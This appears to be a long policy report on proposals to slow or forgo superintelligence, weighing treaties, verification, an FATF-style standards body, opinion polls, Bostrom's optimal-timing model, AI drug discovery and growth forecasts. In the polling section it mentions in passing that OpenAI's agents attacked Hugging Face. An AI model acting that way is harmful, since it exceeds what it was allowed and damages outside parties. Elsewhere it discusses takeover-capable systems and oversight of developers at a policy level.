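In a video message, President Emmanuel Macron of France said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in a country's market. Aguirre likewise wants governments to shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. Such conditions could give some influence to countries without a leading AI company, which cannot join or leave the race but can make racing less profitable if they are large customers.

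Campaigners have also tried to build support for a ban inside parliaments. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning. Miotti runs ControlAI, a British group that lobbies legislators one by one. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the British Parliament had backed its campaign. They warned about superintelligence but asked for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which is less than a ban and does not require a treaty. Their support shows that many politicians are willing to name the danger in public, but the British government has not promised to forgo superintelligence.

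### A pact that binds only the honest

The usual objection to any of these agreements is that they would bind only the side that kept its word. If the United States stopped and China secretly continued, China would win the race to superintelligence. This is one of the central arguments in Washington against sweeping restrictions.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* supports the objection with the example of American chip controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to slow China down, but within a year the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometer chips for a Huawei phone, which the controls were meant to prevent. The article concludes that capability "migrated rather than disappeared". It adds that nobody can inspect a model as they would a nuclear reactor, because the data, algorithms, chips and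 people it depends on are spread across the world.

The chip example shows that a determined state can work around restrictions. It is less useful as evidence about mutual promises, because China never agreed to the controls and would have gained nothing by respecting them. A country that had accepted a limit in exchange for an equal limit on its rival could lose that limit on its rival if it broke the agreement.

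Sanders answers the objection by pointing out that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Under the 1987 treaty, each side destroyed its intermediate-range missiles while the other's inspectors watched, so Reagan did not have to rely on Gorbachev's word. The two countries eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles.

In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it, and the two sides argued for five years before the United States withdrew from the treaty. The delay was tolerable because a few extra missiles did not let Russia dominate anyone. A dispute that long over a secret superintelligence project might continue until the system was finished.

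Another reply is that compliance would be easier to check than skeptics suppose. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could prevent cheating without futuristic technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. These audits could start soon and would make it hard for a well-known company to cheat with its existing staff and data centers, but they would be less effective against a secret military project. Each government would also have to open its most valuable companies to auditors its rival trusted, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been reluctant to give full freedom to publish even to evaluators they chose themselves.

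The objection is therefore strongest against a law that one country passes alone. Its strength against a verified agreement depends on how likely a rival is to comply, although opponents sometimes argue as if a state would have to be certain of its rival's compliance.

### An international standards body

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI for now, because the United States and China each seem to believe they must outdo the other. In *Foreign Affairs* on December 3, Trager (2026) proposes a body that could begin work within months. It would set safety standards, certify the countries whose laws met them and identify those that fell short.

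His model is the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. The Group of Seven wealthy democracies created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, so no parliament had to ratify anything. It judges whether each country's laws and regulators are effective, without inspecting banks itself, and puts countries that fail on a gray list or a black list. Banks avoid the listed countries because a mistake could lead to billions of dollars in fines and the loss of their access to the dollar. The task force has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

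An AI body could work the same way. Trager suggests that members might forbid models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require outside monitoring of developers. They might also allow recursive self-improvement only under strict supervision and only if people could stop it. Anyone could read a country's laws to check whether it had adopted these standards. To check whether companies were obeying them, the body could collect data from the firms that supply computing power and make agreements with leading developers to get information directly from them.

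Members would trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards. The Netherlands could refuse to export the machines that make advanced chips, Germany could withhold optical equipment, South Korea could withhold memory, and Japan and Taiwan could withhold chipmaking materials. Trager thinks the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did.

The threat of exclusion is the most original part of the plan because it creates a penalty for cheating without requiring a treaty between the two rivals. As in the race model, even a small penalty can deter cheating if most attempts to cheat fail.

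Probably no one would impose the penalty on the countries that matter most. The Financial Action Task Force's black list contains North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine but has not blacklisted the country. Taiwan depends on the United States for its defense and would be very unlikely to cut off American companies because Congress had failed to pass a safety law. China already faces many of these export restrictions, so a threat to impose them would deter it less than it would deter a country that now buys freely. China might respond better to an offer to lift some of them.

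A state could also pass excellent laws and exempt its own secret project. Money laundering persists in countries with good laws against it, usually with limited damage, but a single exempt superintelligence project could cause the harm the laws were meant to prevent.

The body Trager proposes would begin with something closer to pacing AI development than to forgoing superintelligence. Its members could later add a standard against takeover-capable systems, and by then they would already be sharing data and have a way to update the rules quickly. The Financial Action Task Force already existed on September 11, 2001, and it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks. If a disaster made governments suddenly willing to promise more, an existing body could save them months.

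### What polls have found

Polls show broad support for caution, though their questions differ widely. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted from September 29 to October 5, 2025, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favored fast development without regulation.

The 64% combines people who would accept superintelligence one day with people who never would, so it cannot show how many support a permanent ban. The institute also campaigns for restrictions, and its question mentioned safety but not that waiting could delay cures, raise prices or let China develop superintelligence first. Few people will favor building a dangerous machine before it is proved safe if they are not told about the drawbacks of waiting.

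A Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. 80% said yes, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. But some of those who said yes may have wanted companies to protect customers' data and had no opinion about superintelligence.

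In a YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults, conducted for ControlAI on January 16 and 17, 2025, 60% supported a ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI and 87% wanted a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. Like the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI paid for a poll on a policy it was already promoting.

These surveys all came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so opinion may have hardened since. More recent signs of discontent mostly concern issues other than superintelligence. A 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times, found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. In November's elections, voters passed about 33 of roughly 45 local measures on data centers. Landes says voters were worried mainly about electricity bills, noise and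 strain on infrastructure. A candidate could therefore win votes by opposing a data center without mentioning superintelligence.

In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveys people in China online, so its sample is more urban and educated than the country as a whole. The question was also about products, and someone who likes AI in phones and hospitals might still object to a system that could overthrow governments. The survey is therefore better evidence of the benefits that Chinese citizens would want an agreement to preserve than of whether they would accept one.

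### Whether a rival's promise changes minds

None of these questions varied what the other country would do, so they cannot show whether a rival's promise makes people more willing to slow down. An experiment could test this by randomly dividing people into three groups and asking all of them whether their own country should stop short of superintelligence. The first group would read that the rival was racing ahead, the second that it had promised to stop, and the third that inspectors had confirmed it had stopped. The difference between the first two groups' answers would measure the effect of a promise alone, and the difference between the last two would measure the added effect of verification.

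Researchers have run experiments like this on climate change, where countries also worry about making sacrifices that others avoid. For *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* (2013), Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve showed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States possible climate agreements whose details varied at random. Respondents preferred agreements that more countries joined and that cost their own households less.

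The findings in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014) fit the theory less well. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries and found little support for making cuts in fossil fuel use conditional on cuts by other countries. People were much more willing to punish countries that polluted, particularly if those countries were violating a treaty.

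If attitudes to AI resemble attitudes to climate change, a rival's promise might add little to public support for restraint, because many people would favor restraint anyway. A treaty could still make them more willing to impose sanctions on a country that broke it. But a country that cuts its emissions alone still reduces the harm a little, and doing so doesn't expose it to conquest. People who believed that stopping AI development alone would leave them at the mercy of a foreign superintelligence would have more reason to wait for their rival.

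Nuclear weapons are closer to AI in this respect. A *New York Times*/CBS News poll in May 1982 found that roughly seven in ten Americans favored a freeze on nuclear weapons. Far fewer supported a freeze that would leave the Soviet Union stronger, or one on which either side could cheat undetected.

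## What medicine would keep and lose in a slowdown

Polls about slowing AI rarely mention that people might wait longer for cures. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) argues against long delays for this reason. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence could cure diseases and restore old people to youthful health. He compares building it to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

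Bostrom asks what would be best for people alive today and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He does not claim that superintelligence is safe, and he warns that his calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### A small chance of a very long life

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so he estimates that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. In rich countries, a healthy person in their early twenties has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year. If medicine could keep everyone's risk at that level, the average person would live about another 1,400 years.

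Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. Success would give people 35 times as many years as they now expect, so even a 3% chance of it is worth slightly more than the 40 years they would be risking.

Nearly all of this gain comes from stopping aging. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, launching it would increase life expectancy only if the risk were below 33%. If all 60 years of life after the launch were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 67%.

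### How long to wait

Safety research could make a later launch less dangerous, so Bostrom also calculates the best time to wait. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, p the risk of catastrophe today, and r the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. The wait that gives people the most years of life is

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch immediately.

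Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% and m₁ at 0.07%. If the risk starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of what remains each year, the best wait is only eight months. A year of research would reduce the risk by about 2 percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year, and an immediate launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them. That loss is also about 2 points, so waiting longer gains nothing. If the risk starts at 50%, a year of research removes about 5 points and the best wait is 9.4 years.

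Bostrom then adds other considerations. People may discount the future, meaning that they value a year of life less the further away it is. Life after the launch may be better as well as longer. There may also be diminishing returns, since most people would value the next ten years more than ten extra years at the age of 1,000. These are the best waits when safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year:

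| What the calculation includes | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| A 3% yearly discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The discount, and life twice as good after launch | No wait | 6.7 years |
| Both of these and diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

How long to wait also depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. In the simplest version, if research removed only 1% of the risk each year, waiting would achieve so little that people should launch immediately, whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%. If it removed half of the risk each year, they should wait 2.6 years when the risk starts at 20% and 3.9 years when it starts at 50%. Waits are longest when research is slow enough to take many years but fast enough to be worth waiting for.

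Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study that system directly. He therefore favors moving quickly until that point, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. His plan conflicts with a promise to forgo takeover-capable systems, because developers would pause only after building the forbidden system.

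Binder (2021) reached a milder conclusion in an earlier model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, by considering humanity as a whole. He was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent. He found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

### Better medicine makes it worthwhile to wait longer

Bostrom's argument for hurrying depends on how many people would die during a delay. If medicine without superintelligence halved the death rate in his model, the best delay from a starting risk of 20% would rise from eight months to about 6.6 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 10%.

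Expecting a breakthrough could be enough to make people willing to wait. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They might then prefer to launch superintelligence in 50 years, because they would decline less over that time than they would in ten years at today's rate. The effect is smaller in his more complicated models, where most safety progress comes early and people discount the future.

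His simple model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which matches Carlsmith's figure of 0.75% of the population. The 2.5% in the model is an average over people's remaining lives, and most of those deaths are decades away. Putting different death rates into Bostrom's formula gives these waits, if safety research again removes a tenth of the risk each year:

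| Yearly death rate before launch | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's assumption) | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 1.25% (half of that) | 6.6 years | 15.3 years |
| 0.75% (about today's world rate) | 11.4 years | 20.1 years |
| 0.375% (half of today's rate) | 18.7 years | 27.4 years |

The waits in the last two rows are somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older. Even so, using today's death rate lengthens the wait from eight months to about ten years, without changing how Bostrom values life.

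In this model, medical progress is a good reason to delay superintelligence but a poor reason to ban it permanently. Even if better medicine raised the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 60, launching superintelligence immediately would still increase life expectancy at any risk below about 96%.

### Disputes about whose lives count

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, where one reader called its central choice a false dichotomy, arguing that people could get very ambitious benefits from AI that lacks the autonomy and generality of superintelligence. Another reader complained that Bostrom modeled safety progress in great detail but never estimated how likely biotechnology was to extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in extending life would make a longer wait optimal, though he said it had been slow so far. He hopes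 less advanced AI might speed it up, and considers this a reason to pause as late as possible.

Others object that Bostrom counts only people alive now. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström guesses that most people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's people. A forum reader added that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on very slim hopes of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was examining one moral view among several and would not endorse it by itself.

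Even a modest concern for future generations lengthens the wait considerably. One reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk started at 20% and safety research removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. The risk would then be about 6%, and they could still expect to live about another 1,000 years.

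People alive today also have different interests. A healthy 20-year-old will almost certainly survive a ten-year delay, while many 85-year-olds will not. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to people who are old, sick or poor would justify an earlier launch. He rejects the idea that life is worth little after 70, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This shows how much old people value their own lives, not whether they would risk their grandchildren's. Bostrom answers that young people also care about their parents and grandparents, so the two groups' concern for each other might roughly cancel out.

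His calculation also assumes that everyone gets the new treatments. If only one person in ten gets 1,400 years and the others still get 40, the highest risk at which launching increases average life expectancy falls from 97% to 77%. If only one in a hundred benefits, it falls to 25%.

A choice can also raise average life expectancy and still be terrible. Another reader pointed out that killing 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would have the same effect on average life expectancy as a 97% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom replied that his simplest model shows only when life expectancy would rise, not that the risk is acceptable.

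### Finding a target and designing a molecule

If less advanced AI could greatly reduce deaths, people would have less reason to hurry toward superintelligence. Bostrom doubts that this would happen quickly, because new treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. The record so far mostly supports him, although AI has sped up early drug development.

Drug researchers usually begin by looking for a target, a molecule in the body whose activity they could change to treat a disease. Insilico Medicine, a drug company, says its AI identified the enzyme TNIK as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. The company also used AI to design a drug, rentosertib, that blocks the enzyme. Singh (2026) reports in *AI in drug discovery* that getting from the target to a candidate for laboratory testing took 18 months, compared with the usual three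 to four years.

More intelligence could help here, since people do not understand the causes of many diseases. But an AI also needs data about how those diseases develop in people, and much of that data does not exist. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) quotes Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, as saying that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients.

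AI has done best at designing molecules. City News Service cites a peer-reviewed 2024 analysis in which 80 to 90% of AI-discovered drugs passed their first human trials, well above the industry average. The sample was small, and those trials mainly test safety, so the result suggests that AI is good at designing molecules people can tolerate.

Molecule design also gets most of the investment. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* cites a McKinsey report that investment in AI drug discovery reached $8.4 billion in 2025, more than double the 2023 figure. According to McKinsey, investors focus on what the technology does best today rather than on the industry's main bottlenecks, such as proving that a drug works.

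### Laboratory tests

Before giving a drug to people, researchers test it on cells and animals. For a drug that patients will take for a long time, international guidelines generally call for a six-month study in rodents and a nine-month study in another species. Faster computers cannot shorten these studies, because the animals must be treated for the full period.

Good enough predictions could make some of these studies unnecessary. In April 2025, the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), announced a plan to reduce animal testing of antibody drugs by using computer models and lab-grown human tissue. Researchers first need data showing that the predictions match what happens in people. At this stage, time and missing evidence limit progress more than a lack of ideas does.

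### Human trials

Trials in people take longer and cost far more. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives these typical figures, which it credits to the FDA:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |

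At these rates, only about 6% of drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. KSL reports a higher figure, that regulators approve about 12% of drug candidates, and says this has changed little in decades. Raising success in Phase 1 from 70% to 85%, as AI may have done, would increase the 6% only to about 8%. Doubling success in Phase 2 alone, where researchers first learn whether a drug seems to work, would increase the 6% to about 13%.

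It is unclear whether AI has improved Phase 2 results. The 2024 analysis found a success rate of 40% and described it as similar to that of ordinary drugs. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that drugs from companies built around AI advanced 45% of the time, compared with 29% across the industry. The 40% and 45% figures both come from few drugs. Insilico's own chief scientific officer, Ren Feng, told City News Service that drugs developed with AI have not yet shown a higher success rate in trials, mainly because too few have finished the late stages.

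Rentosertib has some of the best evidence so far. *Nature Medicine* published the results of its 71-patient Phase 2a trial in June 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 milliliters more air on average than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 milliliters less. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so the difference could shrink in a larger trial.

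In 2026, Insilico began giving rentosertib to patients in a Phase 3 trial. The company plans to treat 320 people at 47 sites in China for 52 weeks each and expects the study to last until the end of 2029. If AI had discovered the drug in a single day, it would have reached patients at most 18 months sooner, about half the time this trial alone will take.

Some companies hope to predict a trial's result by testing drugs on virtual patients. KSL reports that in July a Danish company, BioinvestGPT, gave Reuters forecasts for several major trials. Six of those trials had results by October, and BioinvestGPT had been right about five. It correctly expected a muscular dystrophy drug from Novartis to fail but wrongly expected Novartis's heart drug pelacarsen to succeed. Someone flipping a coin would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time, so this is a promising start but weak evidence.

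The drug industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials, and most candidates fail. If AI could reliably predict which ones would fail, drugmakers could drop many of them early and use the patients and money to test better drugs. Greater intelligence could therefore help even where time and patients are scarce. But if AI produced many more candidates without choosing them better, companies would mostly have more drugs waiting for the same trials.

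Money and urgency can also speed up trials. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it that December. Governments paid for manufacturing before the results were in, and tens of thousands of people volunteered. The virus was spreading so quickly that researchers soon saw whether the vaccine worked. Researchers testing a drug for a disease that develops over decades do not have that advantage.

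### Approval and delivery

As of October 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest candidate is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that the agency expects to rule on in early 2027. People disagree about whether it counts as AI-discovered, because the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

The FDA normally takes six months to a year to review a new drug. AI might help companies prepare applications and officials read them, but a faster review would save far less time than a faster trial. In December 2025, the agency qualified its first AI tool for use in drug trials, a program that helps pathologists score liver biopsies. Officials still need evidence that such tools are accurate and must take responsibility for the decision.

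An approved drug helps only the people who can get it. Doctors can usually cure tuberculosis, but the World Health Organization estimates that it killed 1.25 million people in 2023. AI could help clinics find patients and plan deliveries, but countries would still need money, staff and working health systems. A superintelligence might make medicines much cheaper, but whether they reached poor patients would still depend on what the people controlling it wanted.

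### Which cures might need superintelligence

Narrower tools seem most likely to succeed where scientists know what causes a disease and can quickly measure whether a treatment works. They could plausibly help with many infections, inherited disorders and cancers. For example, Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine, one of the successes that BioinvestGPT predicted, relies on an algorithm that chooses up to 34 mutations from each patient's tumor for the immune system to attack. The algorithm does not need to set its own goals or draw on knowledge of other kinds of work.

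Advocates of superintelligence hope for much more. Bostrom imagines regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys, removing every tumor cell without side effects, and returning worn joints and arteries to a youthful state. Reversing aging would be especially difficult because many processes go wrong at once, and fixing one might not add many years.

Proving that a treatment for aging works would also be difficult. Researchers have proposed testing metformin, a common diabetes drug, on about 3,000 older people for six years to see whether it delays several diseases of old age. A superintelligence might find a faster measure of aging, but people would probably still want to see that treated patients lived longer. Nobody has shown that reversing aging requires superintelligence, or that superintelligence could achieve it.

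Systems that can do scientific research by themselves fall between these tools and superintelligence. Häggström notes that Amodei hopes a "country of geniuses in a data center" could fit a century of scientific progress into a decade. Patients would lose more from an agreement that forbade such AI scientists, as Aguirre's rules might, than from one that covered only systems capable of a takeover.

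### Counting the lives lost to delay

The cost of delay depends on how many deaths only superintelligence could prevent. Multiply the 62 million people who die each year by the share of those deaths that only superintelligence could prevent, and then by the number of years of delay. Against this, a delay that makes catastrophe less likely saves, on average, the reduction in risk times the world's population of about 8.2 billion. For a ten-year delay, the two sides balance at these points:

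| Share only superintelligence could prevent | Deaths during a ten-year delay | Risk reduction needed to balance them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62 million | 0.8 percentage points |
| 25% | 155 million | 1.9 points |
| 50% | 310 million | 3.8 points |
| 75% | 465 million | 5.7 points |
| 100% | 620 million | 7.6 points |

Suppose ten years of safety research would lower the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. The delay would save 820 million lives on average, so it would be worthwhile even if only superintelligence could prevent any of the deaths that occur during those ten years. If the research would instead lower the risk from 5% to 3%, the delay would save 164 million lives on average. It would then be worthwhile only if the share of deaths during the delay that only superintelligence could prevent were below about 26%. Someone who expects narrower tools to cure most diseases would support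 this second delay, while someone who thinks most people will keep dying until superintelligence reverses aging would oppose it.

The table slightly overstates how many lives would be lost by waiting, because an earlier launch would have saved these people only if it had gone well. It also counts every death equally. If superintelligence cured diseases without reversing aging, it might give each person it saved another 10 years, whereas a catastrophe would take about 40 years from the average person. Counting years of life instead of deaths would then reduce the required drop in risk to a quarter of the figure in the table. If superintelligence did reverse aging, this adjustment would not apply, since everyone would have centuries to lose.

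The rules of a slowdown could also change the number of deaths it leads to. If they also held back narrower tools, for example through strict limits on biology models that could help make weapons, that number would include the deaths those tools would have prevented. If governments instead used the delay to improve trials and deliver existing medicines, fewer people would die while waiting.

Under a permanent promise to forgo superintelligence, preventable deaths would keep accumulating. If superintelligence could prevent half of all deaths and nothing else could, forgoing it would lead to 31 million more deaths a year, which would greatly reduce v, the value of abstaining. At today's death rate and population, a century-long ban would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 38 percentage points to offset those deaths. But most of the people who died during that century would not have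 been born when the ban began. Anyone who counts their deaths must also count the later generations who would never live if a catastrophe killed everyone, and a much smaller reduction in risk would then justify the ban.

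## How much material abundance needs superintelligence

Advocates of superintelligence expect it to make people rich as well as healthy. Output per person, the usual measure of wealth, is an average, so it can rise while many people struggle to pay their bills. The prices of energy, food and housing show more directly what an ordinary income can buy, and the hours people have to work to earn it also matter.

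These measures do not always move together. In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people would need to work only about 15 hours a week. Output per person in rich countries has grown about as much as he expected, but most full-time employees still work more than twice that many hours.

### How AI raises output

AI can take over tasks that people now do, speed up research and control robots. Of these, controlling robots matters most for producing material goods. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that a shortage of workers has always held back physical production, because workers, unlike machines, can't be manufactured. If robots could do all the work in a factory, including building more robots, production could grow much faster.

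Automating the last few tasks increases output the most. Suppose a house takes 1,000 hours of human work, and AI does the 300 hours of design and paperwork. The same workers can then build 43% more houses. If machines do 900 of the hours, the workers can build ten times the original number, and if machines do 990, 100 times. Human labor limits construction until machines do all the work.

Economists call tasks that slow down the rest "weak links". *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* describes a model by two leading growth economists, Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and explosive growth might become detectable after 2100. Based on a century of data, they assume that about 2% of tasks move from people to machines each year. They also assume that doing more of one task hardly makes up for a shortage of another.

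*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) replies that the second assumption stops mattering once the weak links no longer need human labor. The timing of general-purpose robots then matters instead. Their arrival might not be enough at first. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) points out that even if robots improved as fast as AI models, mass-producing them could still be a bottleneck.

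Even perfect robots would not remove every limit on material abundance. Suppose a home costs $600,000, including $250,000 for the land. If robots cut construction costs by 80%, the price falls to $320,000, but richer buyers may then bid up the land. A city can also refuse permission to build. American farmers receive only about 16 cents of each dollar spent on food, so cheaper farming alone would hardly lower grocery bills, though machines could also do much of the processing, transport and retail work.

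Energy could become the tightest limit. People use about 20 terawatts. If that doubled every year along with output, it would reach about 20,000 terawatts after ten years, more than a tenth of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growth that fast could continue only if each dollar of output took far less energy, or if people collected energy in space.

### Freezing AI at today's level

Under a freeze, everyone could keep using existing AI systems, and many businesses have barely started using them. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that 22% of American firms used AI at the end of July 2026.

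Firms that do use AI have not yet turned most of the extra activity into products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang finding that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it. Companies could improve at this for years without a better model. But a better model might also do some of the checking, so the gap does not prove that a freeze would sacrifice little abundance.

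Estimates of what existing AI could add vary widely. AI Frontiers mentions a Nobel laureate who calculated that AI would add about 1% to American output over a decade, essentially assuming that capabilities would stay at their 2023 level. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is more hopeful. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, he expects a transformation on the scale of the internet over 20 years, even if AI capabilities froze at today's level.

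American output per hour grew about 1.5% a year in the two decades before 1995 and about 3% a year in the decade after, when businesses adopted computers and the internet. A similar boost would leave output per hour 16% higher after ten years than it would otherwise be. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists two forecasts from 2023, one from Goldman Sachs that AI would add the same 1.5 points a year and another of 2.8 points. The higher figure would make the economy about 31% larger after a decade. Neither forecast assumed a freeze. People would notice gains of this size, but most would still need a job.

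### Growth below the line

Plan A would allow much more, since it lets AI reach the level of top human experts by the mid-2030s. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the economy in the scenario is growing about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033, and countries agree not to let it more than double in any year. Only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, compared with roughly 60% of adults today. A reader commenting on *AI 2040* quotes a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year.

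These numbers depend on a huge artificial workforce. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each* quotes the plan as having 60 million AI agents running continuously at 20 times human speed by 2033. In human terms, they would work the hours of about 6 billion full-time employees, more than the world has. *Plan A by AI 2040* adds that the United States would be allowed 80 million robots in 2032, and that countries could at most quadruple their robot production each year. If each robot worked 20 hours a day at human speed, 80 million could replace about 320 million people, nearly twice the American workforce.

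Some growth models support the idea that material abundance doesn't require superintelligence. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not be. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that a fully automated economy using only existing production methods could double in about a year at the fastest, or about two years (41% annual growth) at moderate savings rates. Plan A's 85% annual growth therefore requires better technology or very heavy reinvestment, which leaves less for people to consume. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* expects 30 to 60%, which seems easier to defend.

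Partial automation would also speed up growth. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* includes a simulation with several added obstacles, in which the world economy still grows 12% a year once machines do 40% of tasks. That matches the best years of East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth becomes explosive only near full automation.

Most economists expect far less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey that asked them about a scenario in which AI in 2030 outperforms all software engineers and runs robots that can do every task in autonomous factories. On average, they gave this scenario a 14% chance. Even if it came true, experts expected annual growth of only around 4%, with 55% of adults still in the labor force in 2050. Doubts about the technology therefore only partly explain their caution.

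Critics of Plan A share this caution. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the plan's economic argument weak even if one accepts its technological argument. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, whose criticisms appear in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, doubts that AI will spread through the economy so fast. Earlier forecasts also give reason for doubt. *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, recalls Ray Kurzweil's 2005 prediction that growth would make America's debts look like a molehill by 2040, and notes that more than half of that time has passed. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, also thinks the projections are too optimistic, but believes the plan would survive much smaller economic effects.

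If the skeptics are right that permits, power lines and a shortage of robots will hold back expert-level AI, the same limits will hold back a superintelligence, so a slowdown gives up less. Expert-level AI and robots could provide most of the abundance anyway if the optimists are right. A promise to forgo superintelligence would sacrifice the most if growth depended on something that only superintelligence could do, such as designing robots good enough to replace human workers.

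A commitment to forgo superintelligence would also be expensive if its rules banned AI well below that level. Plan A permits AI that can do nearly any job by itself, while Aguirre's limits would probably rule it out. In RAND's simulations of 2025 to 2045, economies using autonomous agents grew 3.8 percentage points faster each year than those that limited AI to tools, and were nearly four times as large by the end. A steady difference of 3.8 points would make them only about twice as large, so some simulations with very rapid growth probably raised the average. RAND's agent scenario also assumes that people have solved the safety problems, and solving them is the main purpose of a slowdown.

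### What ten years of delay would cost

Suppose a country that produces $20,000 per person could begin a period of faster growth now but waits ten years, growing at 3% a year in the meantime.

| Growth without the delay | Output per person after ten years, no delay | Output per person after ten years of delay | Further time needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $26,900 | $26,900 | None |
| 10% | $51,900 | $26,900 | 6.9 years |
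| 100% | $20.5 million | $26,900 | 9.6 years |

The last column assumes that the faster growth begins as soon as the delay ends. At 100% a year, people would end a ten-year delay with less than a seven-hundredth of what they could have had by then, but they would reach that level 9.6 years later. A ten-year delay cannot set the economy back by more than ten years unless the economy shrinks during the delay. But some people would spend those years in poverty, and some would die before the growth came.

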